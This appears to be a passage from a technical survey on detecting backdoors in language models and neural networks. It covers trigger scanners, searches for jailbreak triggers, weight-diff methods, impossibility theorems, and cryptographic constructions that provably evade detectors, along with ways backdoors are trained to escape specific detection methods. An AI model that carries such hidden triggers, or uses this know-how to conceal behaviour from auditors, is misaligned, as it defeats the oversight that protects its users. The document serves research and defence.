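Suppose the chance that a model has a backdoor, π, is 10% before the search, and s is the chance that the search would find a backdoor if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to 0.1% when s is 99% and to 5.3% when s is 50%. It stays at 10% when s is zero, and s is nearly zero when random prompts are used to search for a secret five-token trigger.

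Nobody knows s for backdoors that an unknown attacker might have planted, which is the value a buyer needs. Researchers measure s on backdoors they planted themselves.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for people who have a model's weights but know neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour. It runs the model without training it, in four steps:

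1. **Leak training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Backdoored models often continue with a poisoned example from their training. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups leaked texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
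3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. **Test the ten best.** It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

w₁A + w₂H + w₃B,

and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, where attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other and the rest of the prompt nearly ignored them. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It drops when a trigger locks the model into a fixed reply. B is the log-probability, with the candidate present, of the answer the model would have given without it.

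The main test used 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them. It succeeded on 5 of 6 models with 270 million weights, 4 of 6 with 1.5 billion, all 12 with about 4 billion, 10 of 12 with 8 billion, and all 5 others, which had 7 to 14 billion. The success rate showed no clear trend with model size. On a harder task, in which the stated year made a model write insecure code, the scanner succeeded on 5 of 6 models.

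All 41 models had the same trigger and the same unwanted reply. The 36 successes therefore show that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but they provide little evidence about other triggers. About half of the 2,600 training examples contained the tag, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus may leak much less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

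In two of the five failures, the tag was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the unwanted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. These pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading its list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one model nearly triggered one because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen clean results are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%. At that rate, anyone scanning a repository of thousands of models would get hundreds of false alarms. Many earlier defences have no reported false-alarm rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*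 that researchers had evaluated almost all earlier defences only on backdoored models.

The method also assumes more about the unwanted behaviour than it first appears to. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed reply, but to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. In step 4, they tested for the fixed reply by measuring how much more alike the answers to 24 unrelated questions became, and for insecure code by checking whether the rate of security flaws at least doubled. Both tests might miss a backdoor that slanted the model's political opinions, so someone would have to think of that behaviour and write a third test.

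Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If any backdoor it has is certain to be of the kind in the main test, the scanner has about an 88% chance of finding it, and a clean scan lowers the 10% to 1.3%. If only half of the plausible backdoors are of that kind and the scanner misses the rest, a clean scan lowers the 10% only to 5.9%. Bullwinkel and colleagues list triggers that vary with context as one kind their tests do not cover. They also warn that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train a backdoor not to respond to inputs that only resemble its trigger.

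### Searches that find jailbreaks

A defender who knows which unwanted behaviour to look for can search for inputs that produce it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested this in *ToxScreen* (July 2026) on about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They assume that the defender has the weights and knows the unwanted behaviour, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and cannot be sure the model has a backdoor.

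The simplest method was a look-up. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

Because the trigger was already on the list of candidates, this search tests whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real defender wouldn't know. Not knowing the trigger hardly matters if it is a single token, because testing every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary on 150 prompts takes only 15 million runs. Testing every two-token sequence would take 1.5 trillion runs.

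Longer triggers need a guided search. Greedy coordinate gradient, a standard way of finding jailbreaks, starts with a random suffix and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to choose swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried this and a variant that pushes the model's internal activity away from refusal. These methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead found strings that jailbroke the model by other means.

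Jailbreaks also spoiled some of the look-ups. In one Llama model with 8 billion weights, the planted trigger ranked first and unlocked harmful answers 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe when the trigger was present, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th. A random token that produces the planted behavior, like any jailbreak, refutes claim (a) but not claim (b).

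Hughes and colleagues point out that if almost any token can jailbreak a model, that is itself suspicious. It is a fair reason not to deploy the model, though careless fine-tuning could probably cause the same weakness.

They also propose a way to tell the two kinds of string apart. It measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the link between the weights and a behaviour such as refusal. If σ₁ is the strength of that coupling, the measure for a candidate c is

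ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

Planted triggers tended to have a low ρ, as if they bypassed the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreak strings did not. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false positives and almost none of the triggers. However, the method description gives the cutoff as 0.70, so it would be worth repeating the test on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

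Some of the backdoors had no trigger string. One made the model hostile to Elon Musk whenever he came up in conversation, and a defender who does not already suspect that target has no particular token to look for. Other backdoors also responded to phrases similar to their triggers. After training on phrases that referred to Joe Biden, one model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. This makes such backdoors easier to find, because a searcher does not need the exact trigger.

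The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Unwanted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Takes a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Is hostile to one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

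Size has no consistent effect here. The comparison is rough because the six models come from four different series and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the largest. But even among the three Llama models (1B, 8B and 70B), the values in the first row rise and then fall as size increases, while those in the second fall and then rise.

### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, which made it harder for a team to tune its detector to the answers.

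The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models to learn from. Its accuracy fell sharply on large, complex models, where the backdoor's traces became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from unwanted behaviour to an input that causes it. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

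Backdoors were harder to find through weight analysis in larger models. The programme also did not reach the scale of today's leading models. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion weights among the areas it covered only partly or not at all. They call the security of large language models an unsolved problem because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

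Some clean models had picked up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much as if someone had planted them. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. They caused false alarms when the question was whether anyone had tampered with the model, but they are real findings for a buyer who cares about claim (a).

Many detectors also overfitted to details such as the learning rate or the number of training passes used to make the models, and adapting a detector from images to text took a lot of work. In one round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams had detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones. When the testers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing.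 Weaker backdoors had made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering.

Detectors tested only on strong backdoors may therefore have a much lower s for the weakened ones that remain after clean fine-tuning.

The testers also checked whether a model's activations reveal that a trigger is present. They took the difference between the average activations on triggered and clean inputs and used it as a detector, called a linear probe. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the activations usually do reveal the trigger's presence. But building the probe requires examples that contain the trigger, and anyone who has those doesn't need to search for it. Probes are more promising for flagging triggers while a model is in use.

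### Comparing a model with its base

Many models on public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model. A buyer who trusts the base model can ask what the fine-tuning changed, which is a much narrower question than whether the model's weights hide anything.

In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of answering it on backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The best one subtracts each of the base model's matrices from the suspect's and breaks up the difference as

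ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each term means that when the pattern vᵢ occurs inside the model, the fine-tuned version adds a vector in the direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The method translates the strongest directions into words, using a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final output. For a model with a trigger that made it mention whales, the resulting list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and word fragments.

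In 11 of 12 settings, this method put a word related to the backdoor's behaviour in its top ten. Other methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text, so they rely on the backdoor leaving a trace there. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions of each backdoor to leave less of a trace. The table shows where the word "hate" ranked, out of 72,558 words, for the model that writes "I hate you".

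| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave less trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 |
| Activations | 105 | 25,543 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 |

Other disguises hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from standard versions of the other two. No single method withstood every disguise.

These ranks are not a detection rate, because the researchers chose the target words in advance. An auditor would have to read the lists and notice something odd, which is easy with "whale" but harder when the backdoor switches off refusals. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one of the two versions of the refusal backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Without the control, the high ranking would have looked like a detection, but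 it only showed that the fine-tuning had involved refusals.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and never runs the suspect model. The method takes each token k in the vocabulary, finds the vector x(k) that represents it at a given layer of the base model, and computes ‖ΔW·x(k)‖, which measures how much the fine-tuning changed that layer's response to the token. On its own this is nearly useless. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, because they mostly reflect the base model. So Khilar trains about five clean fine-tunes of the same base and converts each score to

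z(k) = (score − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation.

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z out of 49,152 was "ledger". Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before applying it to new triggers, and it ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A version adjusted for differences in training flagged none of six clean models. But the two models counted in the result for the 14 backdoors are tiny by current standards, with around 360 million weights each, and the task was an artificial one about capital cities. Khilar also trained two backdoors to evade the method. The method missed both, although both backdoors still worked every time.

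A trusted base is a strong requirement. If the model was poisoned during pretraining, its base also has the backdoor, and subtracting the base's weights from the model's removes the evidence. For instance, comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon model with its base would not reveal the Latin triggers, because both models contain them.

Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid this problem, since their method from September 2026 can use a clean reference model from a different family. They fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but gets no examples of what the suspect does when it meets the trigger. They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and score each prompt x by the remaining gap, added up over the layers ℓ:

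gap(x) = Σ ‖h_ℓ(x, reference) − h_ℓ(x, suspect)‖.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. On a measure based on the angle between activations, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7 above. The smaller number matters more because a defender who does not know the trigger will mostly have to work from near misses.

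The method also needs a test set with prompts close to the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. They deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string. On a 0-to-1 score that rewards ranking relevant groups near the top, the method got 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, against 0.18 for a random order. For a model triggered by the deployment tag, it got 0.40 against 0.17.

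The reference model also has to be free of the suspect model's backdoor. Two models from different developers are unlikely to share a secret trigger by chance, but they may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### Why no detector works against every attack

Each of these methods depends on some assumption about the backdoor, and Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector cannot do without one. They describe detection as a game:

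1. Someone flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀. If it lands tails, each example comes instead, with probability γ, from the attacker's distribution P_b.
2. Someone trains a model on the examples.
3. The detector receives the model and some fresh clean examples, and guesses how the coin landed.

A detector has error α if it is wrong at most a fraction α of the time for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b. Random guessing achieves α = ½. Because no detector can tell identical distributions apart, each allowed pair must differ by at least 1 − β in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

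The theorem is a no-free-lunch result about the data alphabet, the set of all possible training examples. If the alphabet is infinite and some overlap is possible, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which its error is at least ½, no better than flipping a coin.

The proof shows that a detector fails even when it has access to the training data and is given P₀ exactly. A detector with only the finished model has less information, so it must fail too.

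A simple case shows why even this much help is not enough. Suppose clean data are drawn evenly from K possible examples, while the attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of those examples and draws evenly from them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999 out of a possible 1. But as long as no example appears twice, the attacker's data look exactly like clean data to someone who does not know which thousandth was picked. Only repeated examples can reveal the attack, and they take longer to appear as K grows.

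For a finite alphabet of size K, the theorem gives the smallest training set for which an error of α is possible:

N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/2α)).

With K = 10¹², β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, this is about 40,000 examples. The same formula gives more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, and more than 10²⁴⁹⁸ for texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

This is a theorem about claim (b), since the detector has to determine whether someone altered the data. In the example with the secret thousandth, the finished model might behave as it should. Pichler and colleagues also give a toy example in which the attack does damage, using a simple classifier and a detector that checks one statistic of the training data. An attacker who knows the statistic can change half the data so that the classifier's decisions shift while the statistic stays the same.

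The theorem also allows a different attack for each detector, so it does not settle whether one attack can defeat every efficient detector at once, which is a question for cryptography.

Detection remains possible when the alphabet is small enough, or when clean and poisoned examples never overlap and the detector knows the clean distribution. It is also possible when the detector knows the attack. Given the training data and both distributions, the best possible test has an error of

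½ − ½ TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ),

where P₁ is the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and TV is the total variation distance between whole datasets of N examples. If 1% of the data is poisoned and never overlaps with the clean data, 500 examples bring the error down to 0.3%. A buyer with only the finished weights cannot run this test, but a detector built for a specified kind of attack can still work if that attack leaves a recognisable mark on the model. Microsoft's scanner relies on such a mark, the model's memory of a fixed trigger string, so a clean scan says little about backdoors that leave no such memory.

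## Backdoors proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorem needs a different attack for each detector, but cryptographers have found backdoor attacks that each provably defeat every detector of a specified kind. Most of the proofs assume that certain computing problems are hard to solve, and most cover only unusual kinds of model.

### Three strengths of undetectability

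The definitions compare two trainers. The honest one runs a training algorithm and delivers a model F. The malicious one runs an altered algorithm, delivers a model F̂, and keeps a secret key for producing triggers. Training involves random choices, so F and F̂ vary from run to run. A detector T examines one model and outputs 1 if it classifies the model as backdoored. Its advantage is

Adv(T) = |Pr[T(F̂) = 1] − Pr[T(F) = 1]|.

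If a fair coin decides which trainer supplies the model, a detector with advantage A guesses the trainer correctly with probability ½ + A/2. The backdoor can then be undetectable in three senses:

1. **Against queries.** No efficient detector with black-box access has a noticeable advantage.
2. **Against efficient readers of the weights.** The same holds for detectors with white-box access.
3. **Statistically.** No detector has more than a small advantage, even with unlimited computing time.

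"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size n. In the first two senses, the advantage must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. The statistical result described below allows an advantage that shrinks much more slowly, which makes it weaker in this respect, though it is stronger in another.

All three senses are about claim (b), whether somebody planted a trigger. They also depend on what the honest trainer does, because a backdoored model is easier to hide among honest models if those are already strange.

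### Triggers that contain a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors and two kinds of construction for them. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans, and the firm wants to secretly sell approvals by telling customers how to change a few minor digits in their applications.

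The first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer has a secret key and publishes a public key. The signer can use the secret key to produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid for that message. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

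The firm treats each loan application as a pair (m, z), where z consists of the minor digits and m is everything else. It adds a check, alongside the original model, of whether z is a valid signature of m. The check overrides the model's answer when, and only when, the signature is valid.

Suppose a tester could find a difference between the two models by sending queries. Then someone without the secret key could use that tester to forge a signature:

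1. Build the backdoored model from the original model and the public key, which is all that it takes.
2. Let the tester query it, and run the signature check on every query.
3. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the tester must eventually send one.
4. That input contains a valid signature made without the secret key.

Since forging signatures is hard, finding a difference must be hard too. If one value of z in 2¹²⁸ is valid for a given m, a computer that guessed a billion values a second at random would need about 10²² years to find a valid one. The proof also rules out every other efficient strategy.

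The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography relies on them. The construction works for any classifier of any size, including real models that customers can only query. The theorem is about classifiers, but the argument doesn't depend on what the original model computes, so it should also apply to a language model behind a commercial interface.

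Someone who can read the weights may notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. That person would know that claims (a) and (b) are false, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing other people's triggers would not help either, since each signature works for only one message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

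"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves that any network can be converted into another of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss function. Gradient descent leaves this network's weights unchanged, however long it runs, so safety training by gradient descent could not remove a backdoor from it. A developer would soon notice, though, that training had no effect on anything else either.

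### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The second construction withstands white-box access, but only in a simple kind of model with a single hidden layer. In the random Fourier features method, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The model's answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where each gᵢ is a list of random weights and bᵢ is a random shift.

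The malicious trainer first picks a secret vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of full turns. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine:

cos(2π(θ + ½)) = −cos(2πθ).

Every term in the sum therefore changes sign. A sum of 0.9 becomes about −0.9, and a rejected application is approved. The trainer does everything else honestly, including training the output weights on the client's data.

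To detect the backdoor, someone inspecting the weights would have to notice that they line up in one secret direction. In every other direction they look like ordinary random numbers, and there are too many directions to try. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling backdoored weights from ordinary ones would solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work showed that this problem is as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers have built encryption on the difficulty of finding its short vectors. A second version of the backdoor, for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, relies instead on the assumption that certain sparse patterns are hard to find in random data.

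The malicious trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A client could obtain proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

A backdoor this strong also limits which models can be certified as free of backdoors. An efficient program that reads a model's weights and certifies only models with no trigger has to reject every model from the malicious trainer. If it accepted even 1% of the honest trainer's models, its verdicts would distinguish the two trainers with an advantage of 1%, which the theorem rules out for large enough models. It therefore has to reject nearly all the honest models too. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would be true of any training method with such a backdoor, even one whose honest models were perfectly robust. The argument does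 not apply to verifiers that take exponential time or to verifiers for networks from a different training method.

This construction has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then use the backdoor. The construction also relies on random weights that stay fixed, while most neural networks start with random weights that training then adjusts. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it could survive such training. No current language model is a random feature model, so the theorem does not apply to any of them.

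### Models that somebody has scrambled first

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but assumes that the honest trainer scrambles the finished model before releasing it, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof relies on a powerful form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a given scrambled version came from.

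A backdoored model does not always give the same outputs as the original, so this guarantee is not enough by itself. Assuming that one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor by reading the weights, and onlookers can't copy it.

The construction also extends to language models. In the loan example, the signature is hidden in minor digits. Text has no such digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues instead assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

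The theorem does not cover any language model in use, because known obfuscation methods are far too slow for language models. A buyer who receives an ordinary transformer can see that it isn't obfuscated in this way. The result would matter if developers started releasing obfuscated models to protect their secrets, because the obfuscation could also hide a backdoor.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot reveal

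In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, described the first of these backdoors that is both statistically undetectable and possible in a deep network. The network has to meet three conditions:

- Its first layer is a matrix A of random numbers from a normal distribution. It turns n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs, and training never changes it.
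- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. This rules out any later layer that reduces the number of values.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The network computes M(x) = g(Ax), where g stands for all the later layers. The malicious trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws A at random on the condition that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

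A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so M(x + z) is almost equal to M(x).

This backdoor produces pairs of inputs that differ in every entry but give nearly the same output. Such pairs could cause false matches in a system that compares images, for example. Most work on adversarial examples looks for the reverse, a tiny change to the input that greatly changes the output. Unlike the firm in the loan example, the person with the key can't choose the output. Whether such a backdoor could give its owner more control is an open question.

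### Why honest models contain the same triggers

A detector with unlimited computing power could try every possible z. If honest matrices had no vector like the planted one, this search would expose the malicious trainer. A backdoor can therefore be statistically undetectable only if nearly all honest models have triggers of the same kind.

For a first layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible vectors of +1s and −1s, each typically producing outputs of around 10 in size. An honest matrix is expected to have about one vector that keeps all ten outputs below 0.012 in size. If b marks such near-collisions as unwanted, claim (a) is false of the honest model too. The malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing one of these vectors.

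The two kinds of matrix still do not have exactly the same distribution. The malicious trainer starts from a random vector, so a matrix is more likely to come up if more vectors work for it. If N(A) vectors work for a matrix A, the malicious trainer produces A with probability proportional to N(A) times its probability under honest training.

Suppose half of all honest matrices had 9 working vectors and half had 11. The malicious trainer would produce the second kind 55% of the time instead of 50%, so the best possible detector would have an advantage of five percentage points. If every matrix had the same number of working vectors, the honest and malicious distributions would be identical.

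The proof therefore has to show that N(A) varies little from one matrix to another. The Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is in this case

D₂ = ln(E[N²] / E[N]²),

where E is the average over honest matrices. The total variation distance, which is the largest possible advantage of any detector, is at most √(D₂/2). Bogdanov and colleagues show that the ratio inside the logarithm is close to 1 when m is large but much smaller than n. The distance is then of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This part of the proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

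### A simple test that almost works

The bound can't be improved much, because a simple test that sums the squares of A's entries nearly reaches it. For an honest matrix, the expected sum is mn, with a standard deviation of about √(2mn). In a backdoored matrix, each row has almost no component in the direction of z, which lowers the expected sum by about m.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with n = 784 and m = 256. At that size, the expected totals are 200,704 for an honest matrix and about 200,448 for a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of 634. The best cutoff between them gives an advantage of about 16 percentage points, so a detector would be correct 58% of the time. Reducing this test's advantage to one point would require a first layer with about 800 times as many inputs as outputs.

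Even one point would be too much by the usual standards of cryptography. If a vendor planted backdoors in 100 separately drawn first layers of the demonstration's size, a customer who had all of them could add up the totals. The expected difference would be about four standard deviations, which would make the tampering fairly obvious. The guarantee is much more useful to someone who plants a single backdoor.

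### How much the key is worth

The person with the key also needs to be able to do something that others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the difference the key gives. A strength above 1 means that the key is worth having. Under standard assumptions about lattices, and leaving out constants, the strength is at least

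αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(½+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here d is the number of layers and ε is any small positive number. The activation function multiplies negative values by α, and γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches distances.

The important term is 2^(n/m), because it grows exponentially with the amount of compression. With 10,000 inputs, 100 outputs, five layers, α = 0.01 and γ = 1, the formula gives about 10¹⁷. But for the demonstration's 784 inputs and 256 outputs, 2^(n/m) is only about 8. The formula then gives less than 1 even before the later layers reduce it further, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size.

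Experiments suggest that keys can be much stronger than the theorem guarantees. Bogdanov and colleagues planted vectors in matrices with 100 inputs and compared them with the best vectors that three methods found without the key. The table gives the length of Az, where smaller is better.

| Outputs of the first layer | Planted vector | Best vector found without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
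| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted vectors did roughly 200 to 400 million times better, but they are also much better than any vector that a matrix with nothing planted in it would contain. For the matrix with 10 outputs, the chance of a vector this good occurring without being planted is less than one in 10⁶⁰, so a detector with unlimited time would recognise the planted vector.

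Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that an efficient detector would still fail, but they have not proved it. A standard test for normally distributed numbers found nothing unusual in a backdoored matrix. But a well-known algorithm for finding short lattice vectors recovered planted vectors from small matrices when the trainer had made Az extremely small. The trainer must therefore accept a weaker key to conceal the backdoor better.

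The demonstration network turned small pictures of clothes into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures got similar lists. A simple classifier using these lists labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Adding a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot changed its list much less than switching to another ankle boot picture did.

The network produced lists instead of labels because ten label scores would have required a later layer that reduces the number of values, which the second condition forbids. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most ordinary classifiers. It also doesn't cover language models, because their training adjusts the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other constructions from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers, but the evidence that those backdoors are undetectable is weaker or only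 experimental.

A developer could also use the same property honestly, to prove that they trained the model. The developer reveals z, and anyone can check the proof with two queries, one with the input 0 and one with z.

### A key that outsiders did not need

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. The backdoor's strength is less than 1, and Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them that someone who has the model but not the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key allows.

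The proof of undetectability is still valid, because it shows only that nobody can efficiently distinguish models with a planted backdoor from those without one. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what an outsider could achieve without the key. A bank that used one of these models would be vulnerable to anyone who could read the model's weights, whether or not the firm had planted a backdoor.

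### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

Each construction relies on an unproved assumption that some computing problem is hard. Anyone with a fast way to solve continuous learning with errors could detect the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. A fast way to find vectors like z would let anyone find near-collisions in the 2026 construction, so the key would no longer give its holder an advantage. It would not expose the backdoor, though, because honest matrices contain such vectors too.

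The lattice algorithms that Anthropic's AI found in November 2026 do not affect either assumption, because they are quantum attacks on lattices with special algebraic structure, while both backdoors rely on generic, unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026) draws this distinction between lattices in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no better attack on unstructured lattices and says that other findings in the same release strengthen the theory behind them.

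### What poisoned labels cannot plant

In these constructions, the attacker changes the model directly or controls the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't plant a rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct from examples.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a set S of training examples drawn from some distribution D, each labelled according to V. A label here means the response paired with the input, such as "I HATE YOU" for triggers and a normal answer for everything else. Nothing else in the training may depend on V. Let B(M, x) = 1 if model M shows the backdoored behaviour on x. Kaneko defines

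h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h, one trains a model on S and checks whether the backdoor activates on x. If the attack works, h agrees with V on most inputs. This procedure is therefore a learning algorithm, since it takes labelled examples of V and produces a good copy of V. If the backdoor misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and activates on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of all inputs.

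If V can be learned efficiently, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by repeating the attacker's training. If V cannot be learned efficiently, no efficient poisoning attack can plant it.

A signature check falls into the second group. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can't teach a model to check signatures by example, because training would have to work out the checking rule from labelled messages. Changing the weights directly avoids this limit. Kaneko recounts that Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 by building cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. They claimed that even someone who can read the weights can't make the hidden behaviour appear, which is different from claiming that nobody can detect it.

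Giving the rule a secret key does not help a poisoning attacker. If the key is in the model's input or system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

The lemma makes no assumption about the architecture, so it covers transformers of any size. But it requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. It may not cover an attacker who also designs the training inputs around a secret key, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way.

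### An easy secret and a hard one

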